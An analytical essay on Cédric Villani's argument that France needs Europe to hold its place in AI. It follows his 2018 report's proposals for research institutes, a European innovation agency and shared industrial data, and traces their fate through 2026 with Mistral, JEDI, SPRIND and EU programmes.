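# Cédric Villani's argument for European sovereignty in AI policy

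## Why Villani says France cannot compete alone

Cédric Villani is a French mathematician who entered politics in 2017 and, within a year, wrote the report that France drew on for its national AI strategy. He had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010. In his report and later statements, he argues that France is too small to hold its place in AI against the United States and China without the rest of Europe. He wants to protect sovereignty, by which he means the ability of a nation or continent to decide for itself how it develops and uses AI.

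Villani directed the Institut Henri-Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris, from 2009 to 2017. He then sat in the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, until 2022, and has been a councillor in Paris's 14th arrondissement since 2020, according to the career summary printed with his interview *L'IA aidera les humains à réparer la planète*. The encyclopaedia entry *Cédric Villani* records that he entered parliament with President Emmanuel Macron's party and left it for the ecologists in 2020.

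Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Villani the AI mission, which ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 and produced the Villani report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018). Six people worked on it with him: a researcher from Inria, the national computer science institute, four staff of the French Digital Council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. The mission included visits to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, London and Tel Aviv, among other places. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) describes the summit at the Collège de France in Paris where Villani presented the results on 29 March 2018. Macron closed the day by announcing the national strategy. On 5 April, Villani explained the report to his colleagues in parliament. The transcript, *Compte rendu n° 14* (Assemblée nationale, 2018), contains the plainest version of his case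 for Europe.

### The argument

Villani and his team wrote that countries leading in AI capture much of the value of the systems it transforms and gain control over those systems, while other countries lose some independence. They gave French examples: the education ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft, and the domestic intelligence service used software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. Large American platforms also received almost 80 per cent of French visits to the 25 most popular websites over one month. A country that loses enough independence becomes what the report calls a "digital colony", dependent on foreign companies that take its data and revenue. Villani credits a related term, "cybercolonies", to a 2013 report by the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly.

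Villani told parliament that the United States and China led in AI for different reasons. The American companies had data from users all over the world, enough money to hire the field's stars, and a long head start in buying hardware. He put the gap in hardware investment between the United States and the whole of Europe at several tens of billions of dollars. China had started much later, yet it alone had produced real rivals to Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, helped by a large and homogeneous home market where the state and the companies wanted the same things. Other French officials drew a similar picture that summer. In *La guerre de l'intelligence artificielle aura-t-elle lieu ?*, a paper from the foreign ministry's planning staff, Guillaume and Pajot (2018) put the American share of foreign investment in AI at 71 per cent in 2016 and the Chinese share at 17 per cent.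 They wondered whether Europe, having fallen behind in resources, could still win on its model of AI.

Villani argues that France has too small a market, too few skilled people and too little political weight to compete alone. A footnote in the report gives a rough estimate that the American digital giants were worth $2.2 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion for the CAC 40, the index of 40 leading French listed companies. A few technology companies were therefore worth nearly 50% more than the top of French business, including its luxury, oil and banking companies. Stock-market value is a crude measure of ability in AI, but a better one of how much money each side could raise. The comparison covers only France, so it doesn't show whether Europe would be large enough to compete.

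Villani told parliament that France could not "hold its rank" (author's translation, as are all later quotations from French sources) without the support of Europe, which has a market of almost 500 million consumers, strong research and world-leading companies. He added that Europe cannot move forward with fitting ambition unless France acts resolutely. He had spoken more bluntly on 28 March, the day before the launch, when he told Bloomberg that it would be "France's role to lead the rest of Europe" (*Math Spiderman Is Unlikely Warrior in Macron's Science Battle*, 2018).

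The claim that France needs Europe has stronger support than the claim that Europe needs France, because it rests on France's size, which changes slowly. The second claim rested largely on the circumstances of spring 2018. Britain had moved first on AI strategy but was leaving the Union, France was the second large western European country to draw up a plan, and Germany did not publish its own until November 2018. France's start-ups gave the claim some further support. But other countries can erase France's early lead by publishing and funding their own strategies.

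### Sovereignty without a European Google

Villani gave parliament three keywords for the report: experimentation, sharing and sovereignty. He explained sovereignty as keeping control "as a nation, a continent", so that the French do not become "second-rank players" who have the course of technology imposed on them. But national and European control are different. Pooling decisions with two dozen other governments gives France more say over AI than it would have as a lone customer of American companies, but less than it would have if it decided for itself. The exchange is a good one only if the other governments also want independence enough to pay for it.

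Villani did not think that sovereignty required copying the American companies. He and his team wrote that France and Europe would "not necessarily" need a European Google to compete globally, because the countries doing well in AI had taken very different routes. They judged that the large platforms had already won the contest over personal data, and that Europe's opportunity lay in data from sectors such as health and transport, where it had strong industries and public institutions of its own. At a December 2018 debate hosted by the engineering school EPITA and reported on its website in *2018 ICT and Geopolitics* (2018), Villani called a war with the American giants useless and "doomed to be a losing battle". Since he and his team had said only that a European Google was "not necessarily" needed, the rise of a large European AI company would not contradict his advice against imitation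 as a strategy.

Villani thought the danger came from people. He said in the hearing that the threat, "for now and for a long time", was not AI acquiring autonomy, and he claimed that every expert in Europe working on the subject agreed, citing the French AI researcher Yann LeCun in particular. He feared economic practices that widen inequality, and deliberate manipulation, which was then in the news because the company Cambridge Analytica was accused of using targeted messages to influence voters. He also feared that people would use new technological weapons against each other, in war or in nominal peace.

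The argument relies heavily on this view of the danger, because ownership matters most if the main risk is what the owners of AI do with it. Someone more worried about AI escaping everyone's control would care less about ownership, since a European system that escaped would be no safer than an American one. Even if Villani is right about the main risk, European ownership would address only part of it. It would reduce foreign control, but Europeans could also use AI to manipulate voters and build weapons.

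### The claim from 2018 to 2026

By the December 2018 debate, Villani was less sure that European countries' efforts would fit together. Germany's new strategy, he said, "remains very German", with industry organised on national lines. The main question had become how to bring so many countries together, and he wanted to include those in eastern Europe, which he called "treasure troves of geeks". According to the EPITA account, joint action worked well in law but was more delicate in research. On a visit to Gothenburg, he said in Business France's *Interview with Cédric Villani about AI in France for Nordic investors* that European countries should work together, and so should their large companies, such as Ericsson in 5G and OVH in cloud computing. The interview also served to attract Nordic investment to France.

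By 2021 Villani's argument centred on the obstacles. His abstract for *Building a Europe of artificial intelligence*, a talk dated 21 October 2021 in the Collège de France programme *Inventer l'Europe*, places Europe behind America and, in many respects, behind Asia. Villani asked why Europe struggled in a field that European minds had done much to create, and answered that laziness did not fully explain it. He argued that AI is a cultural and political subject, and that Europe is held back by its cultural and political fragmentation. He presented European success as a "thought experiment".

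Villani's most recent statement is an interview in issue 421 of *CDscope*, the magazine of Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. The issue is probably from January and February 2026, since issue 419 covered September and October 2025. He says European cooperation is "indispensable" for skills and for sovereignty. He considers Europe well placed in research but late as an industrial power. AI depends on telecommunications, data storage and fast computing, he says, and Europe relies heavily on the United States and Asia for the first two. He calls for a determined industrial policy.

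Villani still makes the same core claim eight years later, but his tone has darkened. In 2018 he spoke of American companies as formidable competitors whose investment France should welcome. In his *CDscope* interview he says that the heads of the large American technology companies have a political or philosophical vision that is "a nightmare", and that the American authorities are seeking world domination while fighting an economic war with China. He calls AI's ecological impact "calamitous", wonders when the investment bubble will burst, and says that nobody has a plan. He still names the enslavement of people by other people as the first risk, but he no longer talks confidently of French leadership. Some of the difference may come from his role in 2018, when he belonged to the governing majority and was presenting a strategy that the prime minister had ordered. The change also fits what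 had happened to the gap he described.

### Foreign laboratories in France

A citizen following the April 2018 hearing online asked whether it was contradictory to want France to lead in AI while helping American and Asian giants set up there, when France had no giants of its own. On the day of the report's launch, DeepMind (the Google-backed laboratory behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo), Fujitsu and Samsung had all announced that they were coming to France, and IBM had promised more research there.

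Villani saw foreign interest in French AI as proof that France had talent and momentum. If nobody invested, he argued, that would mean France no longer counted. He thought a protectionist policy would waste this advantage, while competition would push French public and private research to improve.

This is a good reply to a worry about prestige, but a weaker one to a worry about control. Villani defines sovereignty by who decides, and the directors of a foreign company decide what its Paris laboratory works on and who owns the results. Earlier in the hearing, he had passed on his fellow researchers' fear that such laboratories would hire them away. For that reason he called better public research a matter of "vital urgency", and he ranked the competition for talent among the two most pressing struggles in AI. His full position in the Assemblée nationale transcript is therefore that foreign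 laboratories are welcome provided that French research becomes attractive enough to keep its people, a condition he left out when he answered the citizen.

His team was also less relaxed about open markets than the answer suggests. When its report came out, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was about to take effect. The team wrote that if the law had existed 20 years earlier, Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably not have entered the European market so easily, and European companies might have had time to develop competing services.

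Later events support Villani's side of the exchange a little, because they show that people who work for the American giants sometimes leave to start a French company. Three researchers, two from Meta and one from Google DeepMind, founded Mistral AI, a French company that develops large language models, according to its director of public affairs at a hearing recorded by Ville de Paris (2025). But this is a single case, and it would have to be weighed against the researchers who stayed with foreign employers.

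### Whether Europe is enough

France being too small to compete alone does not mean that Europe is large enough, because size helps only if someone can use it. Villani attributed China's advantage to a homogeneous market and to a state and companies that worked toward the same goals, and Europe is large but has neither. His examples of smaller places also complicate his argument. He told parliament that Israel was probably the world leader in AI for health, despite having smaller databases than a large centralised country could hope for, and he praised Quebec for combining access to capital with an emphasis on ethics. Neither has a continental market. He could fairly answer that a strong position in one field does not bring control over the platforms everyone depends on, and that France wants more than a niche, but that goal is much more expensive.

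The report acknowledges the "obvious fragmentation" of Europe's financial power. Of its four priority sectors (health, transport, the environment and defence), the team considered only transport well suited to direct action at European level. In health, defence and energy, laws differed so much between member states that the team thought each country, including France, would do better to consolidate at home before extending its work to Europe.

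Villani proposed starting with France and Germany, with Italy as a serious partner because of its robotics industry. A small group can agree more quickly, but it leaves out more than half of the 500 million consumers who made Europe attractive.

Evidence from business suggests Europe is still far from being a single market. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, says he has signed hundreds of documents to set up companies in about ten European countries and has opened dozens of bank accounts. In Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*, he compares Europe's 60 or so telecoms operators with three major ones in the United States, and concludes that the Europeans cannot invest on the same scale. Tax, social security and regulation differ between countries. Mensch has an interest in lighter rules, but an American rival does not face the same paperwork in its home market.

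Villani's sentence of April 2018 claims only that France needs Europe. Europe's fragmentation doesn't refute this, since a divided Europe may still be the best partner available to a country too small to manage alone. But it does mean we can't conclude that Europe will be enough. His recommendations depend on a stronger claim, that European governments can pool enough money, people and buying power to justify the effort of agreeing. The GDPR shows that they can act together on legislation. His proposals for a research network, an innovation agency, and shared data and computing would require them to act together on budgets and equipment, where they had less experience.

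### Mistral as a test

Mistral is the most obvious possible counterexample to the view that France is too small to compete at the frontier, and Villani admires the company. In the *CDscope* interview he says that among the dozens of large language models, the French one "holds up" and is very well built. He also credits its designers with a healthy view of the world and more concern for frugality than their competitors.

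Three researchers founded Mistral AI in 2023. Mensch told French lawmakers in May 2026 that it had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and a revenue target of €1 billion for the end of the year, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French lawmakers*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported later that month that Mistral would open a 10-megawatt data centre at Les Ulis, near Paris, in the second half of 2026, as part of a €4 billion investment strategy. This is remarkable growth for a three-year-old company, and it counts against Villani's claim if the claim means that France cannot produce a serious AI developer.

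Villani never went so far as to say that France cannot compete alone. Mistral is valued at less than 1 per cent of the $2.2 trillion that his 2018 report gave for the American giants. Isabelle Rauch, who chaired a parliamentary hearing with the company in the 2025–26 session, called it an exception in generative AI and said all its main competitors were from outside Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*. Europe is weaker still further down the supply chain. A witness from Caisse des Dépôts told another hearing, according to an Assemblée nationale transcript, that Europe had no trusted supplier of cloud platforms on which developers build software, and had critical gaps in infrastructure, data processing and AI. The Assemblée nationale record also shows a member telling the economy minister that the gap with the United States and China was widening, and asking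 which sovereign systems France could fall back on if a foreign power "again" cut off access to AI. Villani's warning about digital colonies was meant to raise almost the same question.

Mistral's managers do not believe that France can compete alone either. According to Szczepanski's summary in *AI* (2026), Mensch told parliament that Europe could still gain leverage in AI, but that it lacked investment and energy and failed to use public procurement as a tool of industrial policy. Mistral AI's policy paper for Europe asks for aligned markets, less duplication and faster decisions. Mensch's account of the business also repeats Villani's first premise, that the owner of the most profitable layer of AI can expand down into everything else, while everyone else will import it.

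In May 2026 Mistral's Arthur Mensch defended military uses of AI after Pope Leo had warned against them, arguing that Europe's adversaries already had such tools, RTÉ reported. His stance is consistent with sovereignty as Villani defined it, since defence was one of the report's four priority sectors. It is harder to reconcile with Villani's fear of people turning new technological weapons on each other, because a European supplier can contribute to that as readily as an American one.

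## A European research network and an agency for disruptive innovation

Villani's plan for research began with the loss of researchers from French public laboratories. Villani and his team wrote that private companies, many of them foreign, were hiring these researchers away every week. Foreign universities had been doing so for years. Teaching suffered as well, since the people who left had been training the next generation, and master's courses in AI already turned away bright students for lack of seats. Pay was one reason researchers left, as a new public researcher with eight years of higher education earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage.

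The team also wrote that company laboratories offered real freedom, while public researchers spent more and more of their time applying for grants they seldom won. They therefore rejected the idea that public researchers give up money in exchange for freedom. About 12 per cent of applications to France's national research agency succeeded in 2016 and 2017, and fewer than 5 per cent of those to the EU's scheme for emerging technologies. If they were right, higher pay alone would not have kept people in public research, because they would still have had to spend so much time applying for grants.

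### The 3IA institutes

The team proposed four to six interdisciplinary AI institutes, called 3IA institutes, housed in existing universities and research bodies around the country. An independent international jury would choose them, and the state would fund them for at least seven years at a time. Each would choose its own specialities and run its own affairs. The team wanted them to be administrative "free zones" where researchers could buy equipment by card and justify it afterwards, and where standard agreements would let a company start a joint project in about a week. Full-time fellows would teach one or two modules a year in return for a better salary and money for a small group of doctoral students and postdocs. The team did not expect to match the salaries of American technology companies, but wanted public research to at least double starting pay.

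A single national office would do the legal and administrative work for all six independent institutes, which could otherwise easily draft separate versions of the same contract. It would also organise shared seminars and teaching material, and send outside enquiries to whichever institute could best answer.

Companies could join at three levels. Permanent members would pay an annual fee, scaled to their means, and could place their own engineers in the institute. Affiliated members would pay less and attend seminars, an arrangement that the Technion, a university in Haifa, already offered. Occasional members would buy hours of advice. The state would match any private funding.

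The obvious risk is that this puts researchers and students in daily contact with firms that can outbid the state for them. Villani's team accepted this risk, and even suggested letting public researchers spend up to half their time in industry at industry pay. They seem to have hoped that people who could move back and forth would have less reason to leave for good.

In 2019 the French government approved four institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, which was the smallest scale Villani's team had suggested. In 2024 it made them part of a larger group of nine AI clusters. Pay rose less than the team had proposed. A 2020 research law promised new researchers at least twice the minimum wage, whereas doubling the figure in Villani's report would have brought them to 3.4 times the minimum wage.

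### From French institutes to a European network

The 3IA institutes were also to represent France in a European network that would include centres such as the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and the CWI in the Netherlands. Germany would be the first partner. Villani's team admitted that nobody yet knew what form the network would take, but suggested the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) as a possible model.

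European governments created EMBL by treaty in 1974, hoping to rival the American lead in molecular biology, and they still fund it jointly. Its main laboratory is in Heidelberg, and it has sites in other countries. EMBL recruits young group leaders, gives them money and equipment, and expects nearly all of them to leave within nine years. This suits a continent worried about losing its scientists, because researchers get conditions they might otherwise seek in America. The host countries cannot keep the best of them permanently, so many go on to laboratories elsewhere in Europe.

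But EMBL is a single organisation with its own staff and budget. A network of national institutes can share seminars and introduce people to each other, but each institute's salaries still depend on its own government. Copying EMBL would have needed a treaty, a common fund and agreement on where to put the buildings, far more than the French part of the plan required.

EMBL's best-known contribution to AI also shows that good science can bring little control over the technology it helps create. The European Commission's *Une stratégie européenne relative à l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) credits EMBL with supplying the high-quality experimental data that made AlphaFold possible. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They worked at Google DeepMind, so an American company owned the system that Europe's shared laboratory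 had helped to produce.

Researchers began forming their own networks before governments had chosen a model. A group of machine-learning specialists called for ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, in an open letter in 2018 and launched it that December. ELLIS links research units at existing institutions and runs a joint doctoral programme. CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories that began in June 2018, covers all of AI, and its founders wanted a central facility comparable to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The two networks have increased contact among European researchers, but neither has a treaty or guaranteed government funding like EMBL's. They overlap and appeared within a few months of each other, which suggests that scientists, too, find it hard to unite behind one plan.

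The Commission made its own attempt in October 2025 with RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission's diagnosis is close to Villani's: scattered research, poor access to computing and data, and worldwide competition for talent. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that pools people, equipment and funding to improve AI itself and to help scientists in other fields use it. Much of the work will take place in networks that each cover one discipline. In materials science, for example, leading laboratories would share data in a common format and use AI and automated experiments to find and test new materials. Another network would connect laboratories working on the most advanced AI.

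RAISE started as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. This is a modest start for an institute meant to serve a continent. Villani's team had admired Canada, a country of 36 million people, for putting about €80 million into an AI strategy built around three institutes. The pilot is only a small part of the EU's spending on AI, as Horizon Europe has put more than €8 billion into the field since 2021. The European Commission wants to develop RAISE further under the next long-term EU budget, which begins in 2028. In July 2026, France and Germany were still hoping to conclude the negotiations on that budget by the end of the year, according to the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026).

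The Franco-German start that Villani wanted has also been slow. The two countries' research ministries describe a growing network of partnerships that stem as much from researchers' own initiative as from joint policy (BMFTR / MESR, 2025). On 18 June 2026, DFKI and its French counterpart Inria signed an agreement for a joint AI centre. The plan was to open offices in both countries from July and to admit partners from elsewhere in Europe (DFKI, 2026). Eight years after Villani's report, this is quite close to what his team had in mind, although the centre is a joint venture between two national institutes and has no common European budget.

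### Who proposed the agency

Macron called for a European agency for disruptive innovation in a speech at the Sorbonne on 26 September 2017, when Villani's mission was less than three weeks old. The Villani report credits Macron with the plan.

André Loesekrug-Pietri, a technology investor and former adviser to the French defence minister, leads the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), a private association of companies and research centres. In *Kernaussagen / Introduction orale*, Loesekrug-Pietri (2018) told French and German members of parliament that JEDI's proposal of early September 2017 had led directly to Macron's proposal. The dates make this possible, but he was also asking them for political support and money.

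Villani's team added suggestions for how the agency should use its funds. They wanted AI to be one of its top priorities and transport to be the first field for European action. They also proposed a competition to build a supercomputer, or smaller computing devices for vehicles and machines, using only European technology.

### How DARPA works

Macron's model was DARPA, the agency that the American defence department set up in 1958 and which funded the forerunner of the internet. Villani's team attributed DARPA's success to a few working practices. It hires acknowledged experts for three to five years and lets them decide without consulting a chain of superiors. Each programme has a precise goal but leaves the choice of technology open. It pays three to five teams to work on the same problem for no more than five years, and the agency can stop a project as soon as it disappoints. The team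 thought that a success rate as low as 10 per cent should not cause alarm.

Their example was the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. DARPA asked for a vehicle that could complete a set course in under ten hours without receiving orders on the way. Teams could use GPS and other civilian signals, but their vehicles could not deliberately hit one another. The competitors decided everything else. The report treats the races of 2004, 2005 and 2007 as one competition with prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000, but all three prizes were for the 2007 race, which took place on the streets of a disused air base.

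The two earlier desert races illustrate the method better. In 2004 no vehicle finished, and DARPA kept its $1 million prize. It doubled the prize and held the race again in 2005, when five vehicles finished. A funder that needed to show a result from every project would probably have given up after the first race.

Villani's team thought it made no sense to copy DARPA outright. Europe had less money, a different attitude to risk, and none of the close ties between the armed forces and industry that DARPA relied on. French officials expected public money to meet a specific need and produce a guaranteed result. Purchasing rules were another obstacle, because a public body that had paid for a successful trial often had to reopen the competition before it could buy the finished product. The team proposed writing a possible purchase into the competition from the start, so that the winner might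 gain a customer as well as a prize.

Loesekrug-Pietri told Times Higher Education that DARPA and JEDI first hire programme managers and then ask them which problems they find exciting. Villani's team admired this method, but it named the technology and the first sector before the agency had any employees. The team could reply that a government has to give an agency some purpose, as the American armed forces do for DARPA, and that transport is a broad enough sector to leave plenty of choice. But politicians who are allowed to choose the first sector will probably want to choose the next one as well.

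### Why transport came first

The team singled out transport because Europe had long been strong in it, with a large market and powerful French and German car manufacturers and suppliers. For health, defence and energy, they advised consolidating at home first, in effect a national phase followed by a European one.

This concession narrows the claim that France needs Europe. In most of the fields that Villani's team considered most important, France could begin without its neighbours and would need them later for a larger market and more money. This is reasonable, since a hospital project that has to satisfy one country's law can start sooner than one that has to satisfy more than two dozen. But starting nationally could also make the European work harder, because as each country builds its own databases, contracts and favoured suppliers, it has more to give up in a merger. The team suggested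 a special mission to map the obstacles but didn't set a date for moving from national to European work.

Loesekrug-Pietri drew the opposite conclusion about the agency. He warned that if it started at national level, reaching the necessary scale afterwards would be almost impossible. He also didn't want to wait for all the member states, which he expected to take until at least 2021, so he proposed that France and Germany begin together and let others join. Villani also favoured a Franco-German start for European industrial policy, but the two disagreed on whether national preparation helps or hinders.

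The case for transport has weakened since 2018. In June 2026 the Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation (2026), a group of experts appointed by the two governments, named electric vehicles and batteries among the fields in which China had risen to the top, and wrote that Europe now needed Chinese technology in a growing number of areas. The Franco-German Ministerial Council still wants to find showcase uses of AI in industries including the automotive sector, through a jointly subsidised European industrial project.

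### JEDI's billion

JEDI was the most direct attempt to build what Macron had described. Its members at the launch included the heads of France's national research centre (CNRS) and Germany's Fraunhofer Society, and the chief executive of Airbus Defence and Space, according to AFP's *'JEDI' calls on Europe to find innovation force* (2018). Loesekrug-Pietri wanted governments to finance 50 to 70 projects a year at an average of €15 million each, or about €1 billion a year. Governments would set the broad missions, people from the technology world would run the agency, and managers could stop any project at any time.

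Loesekrug-Pietri had modelled JEDI closely on DARPA. Times Higher Education gave DARPA's 2020 budget as $3.6 billion, with nearly 100 programme managers and about 250 projects, or roughly $14 million per project. JEDI would have run fewer projects of about the same size. Villani's team had argued that a success rate of 10 per cent was acceptable. Loesekrug-Pietri went further, and thought that a rate above 10 to 20 per cent meant an agency was taking too few risks.

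JEDI did not get the government money it had sought. Sifted reported during the pandemic that Macron and the German government liked the idea, but that a joint agency failed to get past several administrative hurdles. JEDI instead became a non-profit organisation funded by foundations and donors. This made it independent of governments but left it with much less money than it had wanted from them. It lowered its target to between €50 million and €100 million a year in grants, at most about 3 per cent of DARPA's budget. Its first project was a search through more than 50 billion molecules for one that might block the coronavirus, and its first announced programme manager kept his job as a chemistry professor in Strasbourg.

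JEDI still exists and describes itself in *The European ARPA* as a network of more than 7,500 people in technology and science, with ELLIS among its partners. In May 2025, its *May the 4th Initiative for Science* invited scientists from around the world to run JEDI's programmes.

There is no good evidence that Villani backed JEDI. AFP did not name him in its report on the launch, Loesekrug-Pietri did not mention him to the members of parliament, and Sifted did not list him among JEDI's supporters. He may have sympathised in private, but his interest in DARPA's methods does not mean he supported JEDI, especially as Macron had already made creating a European DARPA government policy.

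### SPRIND and the European Innovation Council

Germany went ahead by itself in 2019, when its government founded SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation. The government planned to spend about €1 billion on it over ten years, the amount JEDI had wanted for a single year. Although SPRIND was created as an independent body, the government found it difficult to leave it alone in its early years. SPRIND didn't get more freedom to manage its money and invest in companies until a new law was passed at the end of 2023.

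The EU's version, the European Innovation Council, has much more to spend. It began full operation in 2021 with about €10 billion for seven years, or roughly €1.4 billion a year, the closest any European body has come to DARPA's budget. However, much of this money helps young companies grow, and a smaller part goes to early, risky research. The Council also has programme managers, but they work within the Commission's rules on calls for proposals and outside evaluation. Loesekrug-Pietri told Times Higher Education that EU rules on financial accountability and on spreading money among countries make it hard to let managers fund projects as they see fit. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, reached a similar view in his 2024 report on European competitiveness and proposed turning the Council's early-research programme into an agency modelled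 on DARPA.

Europe thus had both money and freedom, but in different places. The best testimony on stopping failed projects concerns SPRIND, the German agency. Nicolas Dufourcq, head of the French public investment bank Bpifrance, wrote in his foreword to the task force's report that the Germans had proved such a body could "recruit, decide, fund, stop, and start again" in Europe. Dufourcq co-chaired the task force with SPRIND's director, so his assessment is hardly independent.

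### A French agency after all

The idea of a joint agency returned in 2025. Wired-Gov's *The Priorities of a New Franco-German Covenant* describes a report that called for a Franco-German DARPA able to fund innovation on an American scale. The two governments were more cautious. They had set up the task force in August 2025. Its members, including Loesekrug-Pietri, concluded in June 2026 that France still lacked such an agency and should create one within months.

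The Franco-German Task Force on Breakthrough Innovation wanted the French body to be free of political instructions, to carry over unspent money each year, and to let its managers commit funds quickly. It would use the same methods as SPRIND, so that the two could run competitions together and invite other national agencies, such as a new Dutch one, to join. Dufourcq described the aim as lasting cooperation "rather than convergence", with each country building its own capability. Macron had asked for a European agency in 2017. Nearly nine years later, the experts recommended a network of national ones, the two-phase approach that Villani's team had reserved for health, defence and energy.

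Times Higher Education's *French innovation funder edges closer after ministerial backing* (2026) reports that French ministers welcomed the proposal on the day it appeared, although the government had not yet formally announced an agency. A month later, the Franco-German Ministerial Council agreed on a roadmap for joint competitions between SPRIND and the "upcoming French agency". Bpifrance and SPRIND had already arranged to connect their AI programmes during 2026.

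Even a free and well-funded agency would need someone to buy what it produces. DARPA can hand a promising prototype to the American armed forces, which can afford to order it in quantity. William Bonvillian, who studies DARPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Times Higher Education that a stand-alone agency full of brilliant managers "won't do it". The task force agreed that public purchasing was decisive, but thought that in civilian fields established companies would matter even more as first customers. Villani's team had seen the problem in 2018, when they proposed attaching a purchase to the competition. That would help with trains or hospital software, which governments buy, but less with driverless cars, which would be sold mostly to the public.

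## Shared data and shared computing

AI researchers need data and computers to train their systems, and the plans for institutes and an agency supplied neither. Villani and his team wanted Europeans to share both. They put their data proposals at the start of the report's longest part because they expected these to strengthen all their other proposals.

### Why industrial data

Machine learning programs learn from examples instead of following written instructions. A translation program, for instance, adjusts itself until its output resembles a large stock of existing translations. The team noted that software translated French into English better than French into Thai, because it had fewer French-Thai texts to learn from. The team also thought data became ten times more valuable once someone had structured and annotated it.

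Villani said in the Assemblée nationale hearing that some AI systems can do without large databases, such as a Go program that generates its own games. But he said patients and journeys vary too much for that, so AI systems for health and transport need real records.

The team conceded personal data to the large platforms and looked instead to data from particular industries. To support the concession, it cited the American platforms' share of visits to leading sites in France, which was almost 80 per cent. Visits are only a proxy for data, but the team added that Russia and China kept most of their own users' data at home.

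For industrial data, the team cited an EU-funded study of 2017 in which about 90 per cent of the businesses questioned said they did not share data with others. This suggests that a great deal of data was still out of the platforms' reach, but also that its owners saw little reason to give it to anyone. The team also knew that a company with years of records and no AI specialists would often take its data to one of the world leaders in AI, which offered advice, design and development in exchange for it. Europe could therefore gradually lose its lead in industrial data through such contracts.

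### How firms would share

Villani's team proposed data commons, pools of data whose members decide together how to use and govern them. La Fabrique des Mobilités, a European start-up programme for transport, already let companies use its data only if they contributed some. The state would act as a trusted third party, bringing companies together and supplying standard contracts, and it could recommend trusts to manage the pools. A working example was the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which collects airlines' data on domestic flights, combines them and returns statistics that the airlines use for planning.

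Each priority sector would also have a platform offering data, software and computing in one place. Access would depend on the user and the purpose. A researcher might work directly on the records, while a start-up might send queries through a software interface and receive only the answers. Companies could also test and sell their products on the platform. Villani told parliament that the organisation that collects and matches the data need not be the one that builds applications from it.

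Some companies would have to open data of public interest, such as footage from motorway cameras, which could help train driverless cars. The team rejected a general duty to open such data. An earlier government review had expressed reservations about the idea, which the team took to reflect an unstated fear that the internet giants would benefit most. Governments would instead decide case by case, and could give access only to public bodies.

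The team also opposed trade agreements that would let data flow freely out of the EU. It called Privacy Shield, the agreement then covering transfers to the United States, a stopgap with too many grey areas. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, which supports the team's judgement. The EU's General Court upheld its 2023 replacement in September 2025, rejecting a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament.

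These proposals are in some tension. Limits on transfers can protect personal records and data pools restricted to members, but once a government publishes data for everyone, American companies can download it too, and they have more computing power to exploit it.

### The driverless car

The team used the example of driverless cars to show why competitors should share data. A manufacturer needs at least a year of driving data to cover the seasons, and what it learns in Paris may not hold in Mumbai or New York. The team concluded that even the most experienced manufacturer could not anticipate every situation alone.

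They put the accepted reliability standard at a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one serious malfunction in 100 million hours. If failures occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/100,000,000). This chance falls to 5 per cent after about 300 million hours, so a manufacturer relying on road tests alone would need that many hours without a serious malfunction to have 95 per cent confidence that it met the standard. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to complete them.

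Although ten manufacturers with fleets of that size could cover the same hours in under three and a half years, their combined hours would prove little, because safe driving by one company's software is not evidence about another's. They can usefully pool scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a bus in the rain, which each company can replay against its own software. The team proposed sharing these at least in part, so that after an accident a manufacturer could show that its car had passed state-of-the-art tests and not only its own.

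Waymo, Google's sister company, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 5 million hours, less than 2 per cent of the total needed. The team was right that nobody could soon prove such a standard by driving alone. But regulators did not demand that proof, so Waymo was already selling rides in several American cities without a shared data pool. Waymo also had the most to lose from sharing, as the company with the most data usually does.

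### Whether data protection is an advantage

Villani summarised his data policy to parliament as protecting and encouraging. He argued that protection was needed to win people's trust, and that once they had it, governments could encourage sharing. The GDPR would apply to any company that processed Europeans' data, wherever it was based, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The team's claim that an earlier GDPR would have slowed Google, Amazon and Facebook is hard to sustain, since Europe had a data protection law 20 years before the GDPR. Member states had to apply the Data Protection Directive from October 1998, and the team itself wrote that France and other countries had regulated data processing for forty years. The older law lacked large fines and uniform enforcement, so the claim depends on the effect of penalties. Heavy penalties might have held back Facebook, which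 depended on personal data, but probably not Amazon, which began by selling books. European start-ups, with fewer lawyers, would have faced the same rules.

Critics of the GDPR argue that such costs fall hardest on small companies, and there is evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They dropped small suppliers more often, so Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew, although the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues attributed the disappearance of about a third of the apps in Google's store to the law, and found that half as many new apps were appearing. Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy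 Laws and Firm Production* (2024), estimated that the GDPR had raised European firms' cost of data by about 20 per cent.

These studies count against the idea that the GDPR gave European companies a commercial advantage over the American platforms. However, users may have been better off without some of the lost apps, and none of the studies measured whether patients trust a hospital database, where Villani's argument is most plausible. What the GDPR does for citizens is a better argument for it.

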